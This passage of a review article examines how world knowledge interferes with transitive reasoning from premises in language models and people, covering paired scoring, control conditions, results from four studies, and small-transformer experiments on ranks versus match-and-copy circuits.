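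Endpoint questions are unsuitable for testing world knowledge because they allow a shortcut and are the easiest to answer from memory, since the ends of a congruent or reversed chain are the largest and smallest objects. Questions about objects inside the chain, at a fixed symbolic distance, avoid the shortcut and balance the influence of memory and premises more evenly.

Jiang and Zhai's scoring method is more useful here than their choice of questions. They gave each model every problem in two forms with the same answer. In the second form, they changed some premises from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and reshuffled the premises. They counted how often the model got both forms right, both wrong or exactly one right. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5 percent on the original form, but it got both forms right in only 56.8 percent of the pairs and exactly one right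 in 32.7 percent.

Separate scores do not show this instability. Over all lengths, GPT-5 mini's answer went from right to wrong in 278 pairs and from wrong to right in 314, but its accuracy rose only from 70.0 percent on the original form to 72.0 percent on the rewritten one. If two accuracies are 90 and 40 percent, both answers can be right in anywhere from 30 to 40 percent of pairs, and finding the exact share requires matched problems.

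The same method would work for a congruent problem and its reversed version, with the same objects and question. Here the right answers are opposite, so each outcome corresponds to a different pattern of behaviour.

| Congruent problem | Reversed twin | Pattern that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Following the premises both times |
| Right | Wrong | Giving the real order both times |
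| Wrong | Right | Giving the opposite of the real order both times |
| Wrong | Wrong | Contradicting the premises both times |

A model that always says "yes" gets exactly one question in each pair right. If the real-world answer to half of the questions is "yes", its pairs divide evenly between the second and third rows. A model that relies on memory has all its pairs in the second row. Paired scoring can therefore distinguish a habit of saying "yes" from recall where two overall accuracies might not. Researchers also need to repeat some prompts exactly, because many systems choose their words partly at random and may change an answer for that reason alone.

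### Controls for a sound test

Shuffled problems allow the cleanest comparison, but only if researchers divide the questions by whether the right answer agrees with reality, as Russin and colleagues did with people. Both groups of questions come from the same kind of chain, with a similar mixture of true and false premises, so the strangeness of the text cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them. If a model scores 90 percent when the right answer agrees with reality and 40 percent when it does not, the real order of the two objects in the question is probably affecting its answer.

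Another confound is that the premises are more often true when the conclusion is true. At symbolic distance 2, where two premises connect the objects, an average of 1.33 premises are true if the conclusion is true and 0.67 if it is false. Researchers can remove this difference by keeping only questions with one true and one false premise. For example, if a piano is larger than a fire truck, and a fire truck is larger than a thimble, then the piano is larger than the thimble, which is true. If a shoebox is larger than a fire truck, and a fire truck is larger than a piano, then the shoebox is larger than the piano, which is false. Both arguments have one true and one false premise, but they differ in whether memory supports the conclusion.

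Each half of the shuffled questions should have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for "larger" and for "smaller". The prompt and the answering mode should be the same in every condition, and the question should refer explicitly to the statements. Researchers should also ask the question once without premises. It would help to compare the two halves with the fully congruent and fully reversed problems. If the model answers questions that contradict reality more accurately when all the premises contradict it too, the model is probably adjusting to the prompt as a whole, as people did in the Stroop task when most of the words misled them.

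For the neutral condition, invented words like the "wumpus" of Saparov and He would probably work better than random codes. The number of problems also matters, because the 5 points between predictions of 65 and 70 percent are about three standard errors with 1,000 problems in each condition but only about one and a half with 250, too few to distinguish the premises-first account from a shifted threshold.

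## How large the effect is

Four studies provide evidence on the size of the effect in language models, but they vary widely in how well they meet these controls. The gap depends on how hard the premises are to use and how well a model knows the facts, so no single number describes it. The tested models also span several generations and did not all answer in the same way.

| Study | Language models | Problems | How the models answered |
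|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues, 2024 version | Chinchilla, PaLM 2 (medium and large), Flan-PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 | One-step comparisons, syllogisms, card puzzles | Directly |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2B, 9B and 27B, two Mixtral models, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, GPT-4o | Chains of comparisons | Directly or with written reasoning, depending on the prompt chosen for each model |
| Geerts and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | Chains of 20 items | Yes or no, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting |
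| Russin and colleagues | 22 models with 1 to 70 billion weights | Chains of 11 items | Directly, and in separate runs after written reasoning |

### Easy comparisons and harder logic

Lampinen and colleagues first posted their paper in 2022, and the 2024 version covers five models that are now several generations old. They gave the models and human participants three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a single premise such as "If puddles are bigger than seas" came with two continuations, "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second follows from the premise even though it is false.

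People and models mostly chose the continuation that followed logically. Lampinen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable content, in people or in any of the five models. Nonsense words also made little difference.

Accuracy close to 100 percent leaves almost no room for a gap, so content may still have had some influence. Lampinen and colleagues also measured the models' confidence by comparing the probability of the chosen answer with that of the alternative. The models were less confident when the conclusion contradicted the facts, though they usually still answered correctly. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, could be highly biased by content on these comparisons, but adding a few solved examples to the prompt brought it close to perfect accuracy.

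The syllogisms were harder for both people and models. All five models were significantly more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. Their main error, like that of the students in the experiments of Evans and his co-authors, was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Logic had more influence on the answers of the large PaLM 2 model, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it did for people. The answers of Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 model depended more on content than on logic throughout.

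GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla strongly tended to call syllogisms with nonsense words valid, whatever their logic. These problems were meant to show how well the models reasoned without help or hindrance from belief, but for these two models they mostly measured a preference for answering "valid". That makes them a poor baseline for deciding whether believable content helps these models or unbelievable content hurts them.

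The third task was the Wason selection task, a card puzzle psychologists have used for more than 50 years. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, people need to turn over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Many people choose the 3 instead, although nothing on its back could break the rule. They do much better with a familiar rule of the same form, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21". In that version, they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

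Lampinen and colleagues required every answer to consist of exactly two cards, so a random choice was right one time in six. Chinchilla, the large PaLM 2 model and GPT-3.5 did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The advantage fell just short of significance in the other two models. Some models also did better with rules containing nonsense nouns than with rules that combined real things arbitrarily, which is hard to explain if familiar words in themselves make reasoning easier.

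The card task provides less evidence than the syllogisms about whether memory interferes with reasoning. An arbitrary rule about letters and numbers doesn't contradict anything a model has learned, so comparing it with a realistic rule shows how much a realistic setting helps rather than how much a false premise hurts.

### Why difficulty matters

Lampinen and colleagues point out that content effects in people also tend to be larger in harder tasks. The premises-first account gives one reason. If a model solves a share r of the problems from the premises, and on the rest gives the answer from memory with probability k, the gap between its congruent and reversed accuracy is (1 − r)(2k − 1). With k = 0.86, as in the invented example, a model that solves 95 percent of the problems from the premises has a gap of about 4 points, and one that solves 30 percent has a gap of about 50. The second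 gap is larger only because that model fails to use the premises more often, since k is the same for both.

The gap can therefore shrink because a problem is easier or a model is more capable, even if the model treats false premises the same way. It could also return when the same model gets a longer chain.

The three tasks are only weak evidence for this explanation because they differ in logic and answer format as well as difficulty. Model size also complicates it. Lampinen and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but did not necessarily show weaker content effects. A larger model may link premises more reliably, which would reduce the content effect, but it may also know the facts better, which would increase it.

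ReCogLab would allow a more direct test, because a user can make its problems harder without changing their logic. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell in every type of task as the number of items grew, though less steeply for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Nearly all the models also did worse on comparisons when the premises were scrambled than when they followed the order of the chain. If difficulty exposes the influence of memory, the gap between congruent and reversed problems should widen with longer chains and scrambled premises.

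### ReCogLab's eight models

In the ReCogLab tests, the models were consistently more accurate on congruent problems than on reversed ones, with random-string problems in between. Some models scored below 50 percent on reversed comparisons. Liu and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart but give no percentages in the text, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the size of the gap.

The paper interprets the random strings' ranking between the other two conditions as "a positive relationship between reasoning competency and factual coherence". The order of the three conditions doesn't establish that, because a model that relied on recall alone would produce the same order.

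The scores below 50 percent are better evidence of interference from memory, since difficulty alone would not push accuracy below guessing. This evidence is stronger the further the scores fall below 50 percent, because a model that guesses will often score between 44 and 56 percent on 250 problems, and between 47 and 53 percent on 1,000. The models could also have scored this low because they took the questions to be about real objects, which the prompts did not rule out.

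### The replication on newer models

Geerts and colleagues report the same advantage for congruent problems in models released in 2025. In their test, the models answered yes or no with little or no reasoning, so differences in answering mode are much less of a problem than in the original.

Geerts and colleagues add little about the size of the effect. Their text gives no accuracy figures for the conditions. According to its caption, the chart they cite for the replication shows how many percentage points two special prompts added to or subtracted from the models' usual accuracy. An improvement of 10 points could start from 40 percent or from 80, so the original gap between conditions cannot be calculated from these changes. The prompt that asked models to picture a number line helped more on reversed and shuffled problems than on congruent ones. That would make sense if the models were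 already doing well on congruent problems, but it is only indirect evidence.

It is also unclear which models the pooled results cover. The main text refers to seven models and describes Gemma 1B as the smallest, but the appendix lists the nine in the table above, which do not include Gemma 1B. The number of questions is inconsistent too. The appendix first gives a total of 12,000, which matches four conditions, three prompts and 1,000 problems, but later gives 32,000 for each model.

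The results are averages over models of very different ability, so a large gap in a small Gemma model could produce a sizeable average even if GPT-5 showed hardly any gap. The replication therefore supports the direction of the effect in this generation of models as a group, but does not show how large it was in the best of them.

### Twenty-two models and five kinds of fact

In November 2026, Russin and colleagues published a better-controlled test of 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from families including Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral. Ten had been trained to reason before answering, and the other twelve reasoned in writing only when prompted to.

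The facts came from five real-world orderings: countries, US states and cities by population, animals by body mass, and countries by surface area. The animals, for example, ranged from wolf to elephant, and the states from New Mexico to California. Each problem listed ten premises in scrambled order, in the form "Texas > California", with an explanation that the symbol meant "has a larger population". The model then had to judge whether a statement about two of the items was true or false.

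This design removes several of the difficulties with ReCogLab:

- The instructions told the models to use only the comparisons given and not outside knowledge, so a model had much less reason to think that the question was about the real world.
- Every pair appeared once in a true statement and once in a false one. A model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50 percent.
- The questions covered only the seven items in the middle of each chain of 11, which prevents a model from answering by spotting an item at the end.
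- All the models got the same wording, apart from small differences in how each one's prompts have to be laid out. The researchers chose it because it gave the best direct answers about people with arbitrary heights, so it favoured the use of premises.
- The researchers also asked about the same items without any premises, to measure what each model knew.

Direct answers were measured by comparing the probability that the model gave to "true" with the probability that it gave to "false". The 22 models and five orderings make 110 combinations, and in 81 of them (74 percent) the model was more accurate on congruent problems than on reversed ones. If content made no difference, this would be expected in about half of them.

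The count of 81 out of 110 covers only whether scores were higher on congruent problems than on reversed ones, not by how much. A model that scored 71 percent on congruent problems and 70 percent on reversed ones would count as much as one that scored 90 and 40. The count therefore shows that the effect was common, even when the instructions ruled out outside knowledge, but not that it was large. A simple significance test would overstate the certainty of this result, because the same models and items appear in many combinations.

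Russin and colleagues plot the results for all the combinations, but they do not explain what the 29 exceptions have in common. Missing world knowledge may explain some of them. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and Phi-4-reasoning, which account for 20 of the 110 combinations, did no better than chance when answering directly without premises. If a model cannot reproduce an ordering, reversing it should make no systematic difference, and about half of the model's comparisons should come out the "wrong" way by chance, which would produce about ten exceptions across the four models.

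Some of the others could be small gaps that chance hid or reversed. Each condition had 420 questions per combination, so the difference between two accuracies near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and chance could easily reverse a gap of 2 or 3 points. The standard error is larger if a model tends to repeat its answer when only the order of the premises changes. A model that used the premises almost perfectly would also have little or no gap. Sorting the 29 exceptions by each model's accuracy without premises would show how many could be due to a lack of knowledge.

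### Stronger knowledge, worse reversed accuracy

Russin and colleagues also tested whether the effect grows with what a model knows. They built 19 extra sets of items with different size gaps. An item was about twice as large as the one six places below it in the most tightly spaced sets, and about 56 times as large in the most widely spaced. Widely spaced items should be easier to order from memory, just as it is easier to recall that an elephant outweighs a wolf than that a zebra outweighs an elk.

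Across models and sets of items, excluding the four models that did no better than chance, higher accuracy without premises was associated with lower accuracy on reversed problems. This pattern is better evidence for interference from memory than the count of 81 is, because differences in general ability would tend to produce the opposite result. A more capable model should both know more about populations and follow premises better, so its two scores should rise together.

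Comparing widely and closely spaced lists cannot separate the effect of memory strength from that of the premises, because spacing changes both. Reversing a closely spaced list might produce the statement that an elk is heavier than a zebra, which is false but not absurd. Reversing a widely spaced list produces statements that are much less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. If improbable sentences are harder to process, accuracy would fall for that reason too.

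The scores on reversed problems are consistent with this possibility. Russin and colleagues note that accuracy on these problems rarely fell far below 50 percent. They think conflict with stored knowledge mostly pushed the models towards guessing rather than towards the real order. A model that simply ignored false premises and recalled the facts would score close to zero, so that explanation fits the results poorly.

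Liu and colleagues did find scores below 50 percent, and the instructions may explain part of the difference. Their prompts allowed a model to answer about the real world, whereas Russin and colleagues told their models not to. Some of the effect in ReCogLab may therefore have come from an unclear question. But the gap remained with the clearer instruction, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. All these results are for direct answers. When the models could reason in writing, accuracy on reversed problems rose in most combinations.

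### Animal weights in people

The human experiment by Russin and colleagues gives the clearest percentages. Each participant answered 48 questions. At an average symbolic distance, the researchers' statistical model implies that a typical person would be about 98 percent accurate in the congruent group (49 people) and 79 percent accurate in the shuffled group (50 people).

The response times show that those two figures measure different abilities. The median was 1.9 seconds in the congruent group and 10.3 seconds in the shuffled group. Two seconds is hardly enough to read eight statements, let alone link them, so many people in the congruent group must have recalled the answer. People in that group were also much more likely than the others to say they had often or always relied on real-world knowledge.

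A comparison within the shuffled group is fairer, because its members all faced the same kind of text. The percentages of correct answers were these:

| Animals in the question | Statements agree with the real order of the two | Statements contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the stated order | 95 | 76 |
| Two to six steps apart | 83–87 | 56–61 |

The difference was 19 points for neighbouring animals, even though one of the statements already contained the answer, and about 25 points for animals farther apart, where people had to combine statements. Lampinen and colleagues found no reliable difference when people worked from a single premise about puddles and seas, but here, even for neighbouring animals, people had to find the right statement among eight.

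The shuffled task was also harder to complete. Twelve people in that group dropped out, compared with two in the congruent group. The researchers excluded another 17 people from the shuffled group and one from the congruent group for answering at chance. These exclusions raised the shuffled group's average accuracy, so they probably made the difference between the groups look smaller. When the researchers included the people who had answered at chance, bringing the shuffled group to 66, the difference was still highly significant.

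The researchers deliberately kept any participant who ignored the statements and answered from world knowledge, even though this would give correct answers to only half of the shuffled questions. The average gap of about 25 points may therefore reflect a mix of people who were slightly influenced by what they knew and a few who relied on it completely.

Comparing these percentages with the models' direct answers does not show whether people or models are more biased. People had up to 50 seconds per question and could reread the statements, which is closer to written reasoning than to an immediate answer. Russin and colleagues also split people's results on the shuffled questions by whether the question agreed with reality, but reported only overall shuffled accuracy for the models.

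### The newest models

The most recent models tested in the four studies date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Russin and colleagues also used newer systems, including versions of Claude Fable and GPT-6.1, but only as assistants for tasks such as writing code and searching the literature.

The older results do not reliably predict the size of the effect in newer models. If a newer model solves nearly every 11-item problem from the premises, its gap on those problems will be close to zero. It will probably also recall country populations and animal weights more accurately than the models in these studies, so memory could have a stronger influence on the problems it fails to solve. To test this, researchers would need chains long enough that the model sometimes fails.

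They would also need to control how the model answers. Russin and colleagues read the probabilities of "true" and "false" directly from each model. This is straightforward when the weights can be downloaded, but not always possible when a company offers the model only as a service. Geerts and colleagues turned GPT-5's reasoning down to its lowest setting, which may still leave some reasoning in place. A small gap could then mean either that the model follows false premises easily or that it reasoned through them before answering.

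## Orderings learned in training and orderings read from the prompt

A model may be able to answer a congruent problem from memory without having seen that comparison in training. Suppose training has left the model with something like one number for each object, such as 4 for a piano, 3 for a suitcase, 2 for a shoebox and 1 for a thimble. Training on comparisons between neighbours would be enough to put these numbers in order. The model could then infer that the piano is larger than the shoebox because 4 is more than 2. It needs no separate rule of transitivity, since the order of numbers is already transitive.

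### One number per item

The numbers in a network are unlikely to be exact. Russin and colleagues represent the inaccuracy as a random error added to the difference between two ranks. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability of a correct answer about two items d steps apart is

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. They use σ = 3 as an illustration. Neighbours then differ by 1, and an error of more than 1 in the wrong direction reverses the answer. That happens 37 percent of the time, so accuracy is 63 percent. For items six steps apart the error would have to exceed 6, which is two standard deviations, and accuracy is 98 percent.

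Psychologists call this improvement the *symbolic distance effect* and have found it in people and several other species. A reasoner who linked premises one at a time would probably do worse at longer distances.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, offers a mathematical reason why a network trained only on neighbouring pairs should arrive at one number per item instead of memorizing each pair separately. A network represents each item as a list of numbers called an embedding. Many training procedures include weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's numbers unless they help to fit the training data. Suppose the network reads the order of two items from their positions along one direction in the space of embeddings, and must keep neighbours at least a fixed margin apart. Weight decay then removes any part of an embedding that lies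 off this direction, because that part adds to the embedding's size without helping to order the items. The embeddings end up on a line, and the smallest positions that satisfy the margin are evenly spaced around zero. With a margin of 1, five items end up at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

The argument assumes that the network reads order from a single direction. It explains why the embeddings would then collapse onto a line, but not why the network would learn this method instead of memorizing pairs.

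Singh tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The test networks had one layer and were trained only on neighbouring pairs from chains of 10, 15 or 20 items. They got the training pairs right almost at once and the distant pairs only later. With 15 items, position along the main direction of the embeddings correlated at 0.96 with true rank, and the network was more confident about more distant pairs. The embeddings never formed a line ordered by rank when the networks were trained without weight decay.

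The ability was also temporary, as both the line of ranks and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated with further training. Singh reports each network at the point where it did best on the unseen pairs, so the results show that this kind of training can produce a line of ranks, but they don't show that it reliably ends with one.

The end items were farther from their neighbours than the middle items were from theirs. Singh attributes this to an end item having only one neighbour, but the mathematical argument already accounts for that and still gives even spacing. A more likely reason is that real training has no fixed margin, so the network gains a little from widening any gap. Weight decay penalizes widening a middle gap more, because that pushes all the items outwards, whereas widening an end gap moves mainly one item.

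### Seven images and two ways of learning

Geerts and colleagues compared orderings learned in training with orderings read from the prompt, using the same small network, a transformer with two attention layers. The items were images of handwritten characters. Each input was a series of image pairs, with a label after each pair showing which image ranked higher, and then a final pair for the network to judge.

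To study learning in the weights, Geerts and colleagues gave seven images, A to G, a fixed order throughout training. The pairs before the question showed unrelated images with random labels, so the network could learn the order only through changes to its weights. All the training questions were about neighbours, such as A and B. When they then tested every pair, the network did better than chance at all distances and best when the items were farthest apart. It also did better on questions that included A or G, the two end items. In the network's final layer, the pairs lay along a continuum from G–A to A–G, with neighbours in the middle, as they would if the network compared ranks.

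To study learning from the prompt, they drew a new order for every series, so storing any particular order in the weights would not help. The series now contained all six neighbouring pairs in both directions, correctly labelled, and the question repeated one of them. About 12,000 steps into training, the network's accuracy on these questions rose abruptly, and it went on to answer them well. But it stayed at chance on non-neighbouring pairs without an end item, such as B and D, even though the prompt contained enough information to work out that B ranks above D.

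This shows what the network tended to learn, which may differ from what it could learn. When it learned from the prompt, every training question's answer was in the prompt, so it never had to link two premises. When it learned in its weights, it had no answer to copy, which explains part of the difference between the two conditions.

### How match-and-copy works

Geerts and colleagues found that the network answered from the prompt with an *induction circuit*, an arrangement of attention heads that finds an earlier match for the current input and copies what followed it. It works in three steps:

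1. In the first layer, heads at each label's position attend to the position just before it. The label after the pair B–C, for example, now carries information about that pair.
2. In the second layer, heads at the question's position attend most strongly to the label whose pair matches the question.
3. These heads copy the label, which becomes the answer.

For the question B–C, the circuit finds the label "higher" and gives the right answer. B–D has no matching pair, and its partial matches cancel out. When B is in first place, it is higher than C but lower than A. When D is in second place, C is higher than it but E is lower. A question with an end item is easier because A in first place has only one partial match, A–B, and nothing offsets it. A network can therefore do better than chance on A–C without transitive inference.

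To check that the circuit produced the answers, Geerts and colleagues switched off all but two of the eight heads in the second layer. They kept the same head on each time and varied which other head stayed on. The more strongly that other head attended to the matching pair, the more accurate the network was.

The network learned to generalize from the prompt when its training was changed. When the training questions included distant pairs, it learned to answer them, although it did no better at longer distances than at shorter ones. It also generalized after training only on linear regression, without any orderings. In that task, the network received 12 examples of inputs and outputs related by a linear formula and had to predict the output for another input. The formula changed with each prompt, so the network had to infer it from the examples. When Geerts and colleagues gave this network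 ordered images, it judged distant pairs correctly and did best at the longest distances. They found no induction circuit in it.

In Geerts and colleagues' explanation, a linear formula gives each item in a pair its own contribution to the result. The simplest formula that gives +1 for A–B and +1 for B–C assigns falling scores to A, B and C and subtracts the second item's score from the first's. It therefore gives +2 for A–C, a pair that was not in the prompt. The network in effect ranked the items while its weights stayed fixed, so ranks do not have to come from stored knowledge. Geerts and colleagues repeated the main experiments ten times with different random starting points and got the same patterns.

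### Comparing ranks or stepping through premises

Russin and colleagues generalize this contrast into two strategies. The *geometric* strategy ranks the items in advance. It assigns 0 to any one item, then numbers the items above it 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those below it −1, −2, −3 and so on. Answering a question then only requires comparing two numbers. In a trained network, gradual weight changes replace this explicit numbering.

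In the *algebraic* strategy, the reasoner prepares nothing before the question. If one premise contains both items in the question, it gives the answer directly. Otherwise the reasoner starts from the first item, picks one of its neighbours at random and follows the premises in that direction. Suppose Leo is taller than Max, Max than Owen and Owen than Zoe, and the question is whether Max is taller than Zoe. Going down from Max leads through Owen to Zoe, so Max is taller. Going up, the chain ends at Leo without reaching Zoe, so Zoe must be below Max, which gives the same answer.

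If two items in a chain of n items are d positions apart and not neighbours, the walk between them takes (n − 1 + d)/4 steps on average. Russin and colleagues assume that the reasoner has a limit of one to five steps, each equally likely, and guesses if it reaches the limit before finishing the walk. The table applies their assumptions to a chain of nine items whose ends never appear in questions.

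| Symbolic distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric: accuracy (percent) | 63 | 75 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| Algebraic: average steps | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Algebraic: accuracy (percent) | 100 | 85 | 83 | 80 | 78 | 75 |

Accuracy from stored ranks rises with distance for any amount of noise, but the fall in the last row depends on the step limit. If the reasoner could never take more than one step, accuracy would rise from 55 percent at distance 2 to 75 percent at distance 6. Items that far apart lie next to the ends of the chain, so a walk in the wrong direction reaches the end almost immediately, which shows that the other item lies in the opposite direction.

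Ranking also takes work once for every ordering, while stepping takes work for every question. In an illustration by Russin and colleagues, learning an ordering takes 160 units of work and each operation when answering takes 1 unit. If 500 questions draw evenly on the pairs among seven items, the average distance is 2.67 and stepping takes about 1,330 units, however many orderings there are. Ranking takes 660 units for one ordering and 2,100 for ten, and it takes less work than stepping for up to five orderings. Nobody has measured these amounts of work in a language model, but the example shows why ranking suits the sizes of animals, which stay the same from one text to the next, and stepping suits the heights of people called Leo and Max, which can change with each text.

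By the same reasoning, a model should not rank items that appear only in the prompt, because ranking them would require working through every premise to answer one question. This argument fits a person who reads premises one by one better than it fits a transformer, which processes the whole prompt before answering anyway. The network that Geerts and colleagues trained on regression did rank items from the prompt. Russin and colleagues suggest two other reasons why language models might not rank such items. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before answering directly, and a method that handles long distances in one pass may be hard to learn.

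### Distance effects in people and language models

Russin and colleagues tested the opposite predictions in people by having 40 participants learn which objects a group of aliens preferred. The participants learned one order of seven pictures from 100 questions with feedback, each about two neighbours in that order. Clues on the screen showed which of the two pictures the aliens liked better, but grey boxes covered the clues in 10 of the questions. Participants then answered 40 questions about the learned pictures with the clues covered, and 40 about new pictures with all the necessary clues in view.

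Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 77 percent from memory and 78 percent from clues, but distance affected it in opposite ways. Each extra step of distance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3 when people relied on memory and by about 0.7 when they relied on clues. Response times fitted the two strategies even better than accuracy did. Answers from memory took 1.7 to 3.3 seconds for every pair, with no reliable effect of distance. Answers from clues took about 5 seconds for neighbours and 15 seconds for the most distant pair.

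The pattern is clearer in the group than in individuals. Only 22 of the 40 participants were both more accurate on distant pairs when answering from memory and less accurate on them when using clues, although 39 took longer on distant pairs when using clues. Each test had 40 questions covering six distances, which gives only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy at each distance, so some of the 18 exceptions are probably due to chance.

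People also seemed to change strategy as they learned. In the first half of training, they made more errors when they had to combine more clues. In the second half, the number of clues hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests they had begun to remember the order. The experiment with animal weights gave similar results without any training. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements matched the animals' real weights and fell with distance when the order was shuffled.

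Russin and colleagues gave their 22 language models two comparable tests, both with direct answers. In one, the models answered questions about the five real orderings from memory, without premises. In the other, they answered from premises about people's heights or the populations of invented cities. Four models did no better than chance without premises. Of the other 18, 15 became more accurate from memory, but less accurate from premises, as the items being compared got further apart in the ordering.

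The results are less uniform in the full set. Without premises, accuracy was higher at distance 6 than at distance 1 in 82 of 110 combinations of model and ordering. With premises, accuracy was lower at distance 6 than at distance 1 in 15 of the 22 models. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that Rane and colleagues (2025) and Wu and Deng (2025) had reported the usual distance effect, in which answers are better at longer distances, when language models took the order from the prompt.

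Neither result by itself shows which strategy the models use. For the questions without premises, the researchers chose the spacing between items by testing one of the models, Qwen3-32B, in advance. They wanted accuracy to be near chance for neighbours and near perfect for items six steps apart, so they partly built the rise in accuracy with distance into the test. Countries six places apart also differ in population by a factor of about 18, so a model that had memorized rough population figures would compare them more accurately than neighbours, even if it had never ranked the countries.

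The fall in accuracy with distance when premises are given could also have another explanation. A model that only matched and copied text from the prompt would do well on neighbours, whose order the prompt states, and guess on all other pairs. Its accuracy would be lower at distance 6 than at distance 1 even though it did no step-by-step reasoning. A steady decline from distance 2 onwards would be better evidence of such reasoning. So would response times that increased with distance, as the human participants' did.

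Distant pairs need not be harder, even for a real step-by-step method. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers to write out intermediate steps in four ways. Three needed more steps for more distant pairs, but the fourth, which wrote down each newly inferred relation instead of copying premises, needed slightly fewer. The regression-trained network took its ordering from the prompt and still did best on distant pairs. Together, these results make the distance effect a clue to how a model compares items, not to where it got the facts.

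### Repetition and variety in training

If ranking helps only when the same ordering recurs, the mix of problems in training should influence which strategy a network acquires. Russin and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items, with a marker at the start of each problem to identify its ordering. They set the frequency of the mth ordering in proportion to 1/m^α. With α = 0, each ordering makes up 1 percent of the training problems. With α = 2, the most common ordering makes up 61 percent, and with α = 4 it makes up 92 percent.

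They trained ten networks at each of 14 values of α from 0 to 10. As the training became more repetitive, the networks got better at answering from memory and worse at working out a new ordering from the prompt. Between α = 2 and α = 4, they did well at both. A network can therefore learn both abilities from the same training. Language models presumably do too, because their training text repeats some facts constantly and mentions others once.

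Part of the improvement in memory comes from how it was tested. The memory questions followed the same frequencies as the training problems, so at high values of α nearly all of them were about one ordering. A network that had learned only that ordering would score almost perfectly, while at α = 0 it would need to know all 100 orderings to do so.

Conflict between orderings mattered more than their number. Russin and colleagues gave networks further training on one to ten orderings, using either the same seven items each time or a new set for each ordering. When they then tested memory for the first ordering, accuracy fell faster if the orderings rearranged the same items. Descriptions of real sizes seldom conflict in this way. Most texts are consistent with elephants being larger than mice, though one may occasionally describe a giant mouse or a toy elephant.

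### From small networks to large models

Geerts and colleagues suggest that results from their small networks could explain why language models do better on congruent problems. Learning in the weights led to transitive generalization in those networks, and congruent problems let a language model use what it has learned in its weights. But the small network had seen the seven images only in the experiment, and it had never been given the answer to a question about B and D. A language model may have read that whales are larger than goldfish, or read the length of each animal in metres. Either would let it solve the congruent problem without ever having inferred an unstated comparison from stated ones.

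Evidence that a language model represents ranks does not show how it acquired them. Singh looked for ordered representations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using the digits 0 to 9, the months and a list of adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". One of the main directions of variation among the digits had a correlation of about 0.81 with their order. For the months the correlation was 0.41, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 12 items. Singh attributes the weak correlation to the cycle of the months, in which December is next to January. The directions for the three sets were almost unrelated, so the model does not seem to use one general scale for all ordered sets. Singh also points out that training text is full of number sequences, calendars and words for size. The model could have learned the order of the digits by reading them in sequence thousands of times.

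A better test is to teach a language model an ordering that cannot have been in its earlier training data. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, did this with two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen3.5 models, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. They trained the models further on which of two sports teams was likely to win, using only neighbouring pairs from a hierarchy of nine teams, some real and some invented. The models then answered correctly about pairs that were not in this training, including pairs of invented teams. This is good evidence that language models can generalize transitively from relations learned in their weights, at least in small models after concentrated training on one hierarchy.

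Familiar content helped here as well. When the items were poker hands, the models generalized better from the true order of the hands than from its exact reverse. They may have learned the true order more easily because it fitted what they knew, or they may have already known how some of the distant hands compared. Using invented teams avoids this ambiguity.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model about relations by training the models' representations of the items. Here too, both models did better in most tests with this training than when they had to learn the relation from examples in the prompt.

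Cheng and Lippl's mathematical account helps explain how a network can use both ranks and memorized pairs. In their simplified model, the network's answer for an unseen pair is the difference between the two items' ranks. For a pair from the training data, the network adds a memorized term specific to that pair. A network with only ranks generalizes perfectly but cannot learn an exception, while a network with only memorized pairs cannot generalize at all.

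A single exception can distort comparisons that have nothing to do with it. For example, if nine items are in order except that item 6 beats item 4, then items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ranks alone could treat these three as equal, with the values 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3. But a network under pressure to keep its numbers small can make them much smaller by restarting the ranks after the loop. Items 1 to 4 could have the ranks 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, item 5 the rank 0, and items 6 to 9 the same four ranks as the first group. Neighbours outside the loop are still in the right order, and the network can memorize the pairs inside it, but item 3 now wrongly ranks below item 7.

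The theory predicts a compromise between these two arrangements, and whether item 3 beats item 7 depends on how readily the network memorizes pairs. The language models made errors of this kind. After training with an exception, they generally did better than chance when comparing two items before the loop or two items after it. When the two items were on opposite sides of the loop, some models did well and others scored below 50 percent. Orderings that a model learns from ordinary text, which contains mistakes and special cases, may therefore be less tidy than the line in a seven-item experiment.

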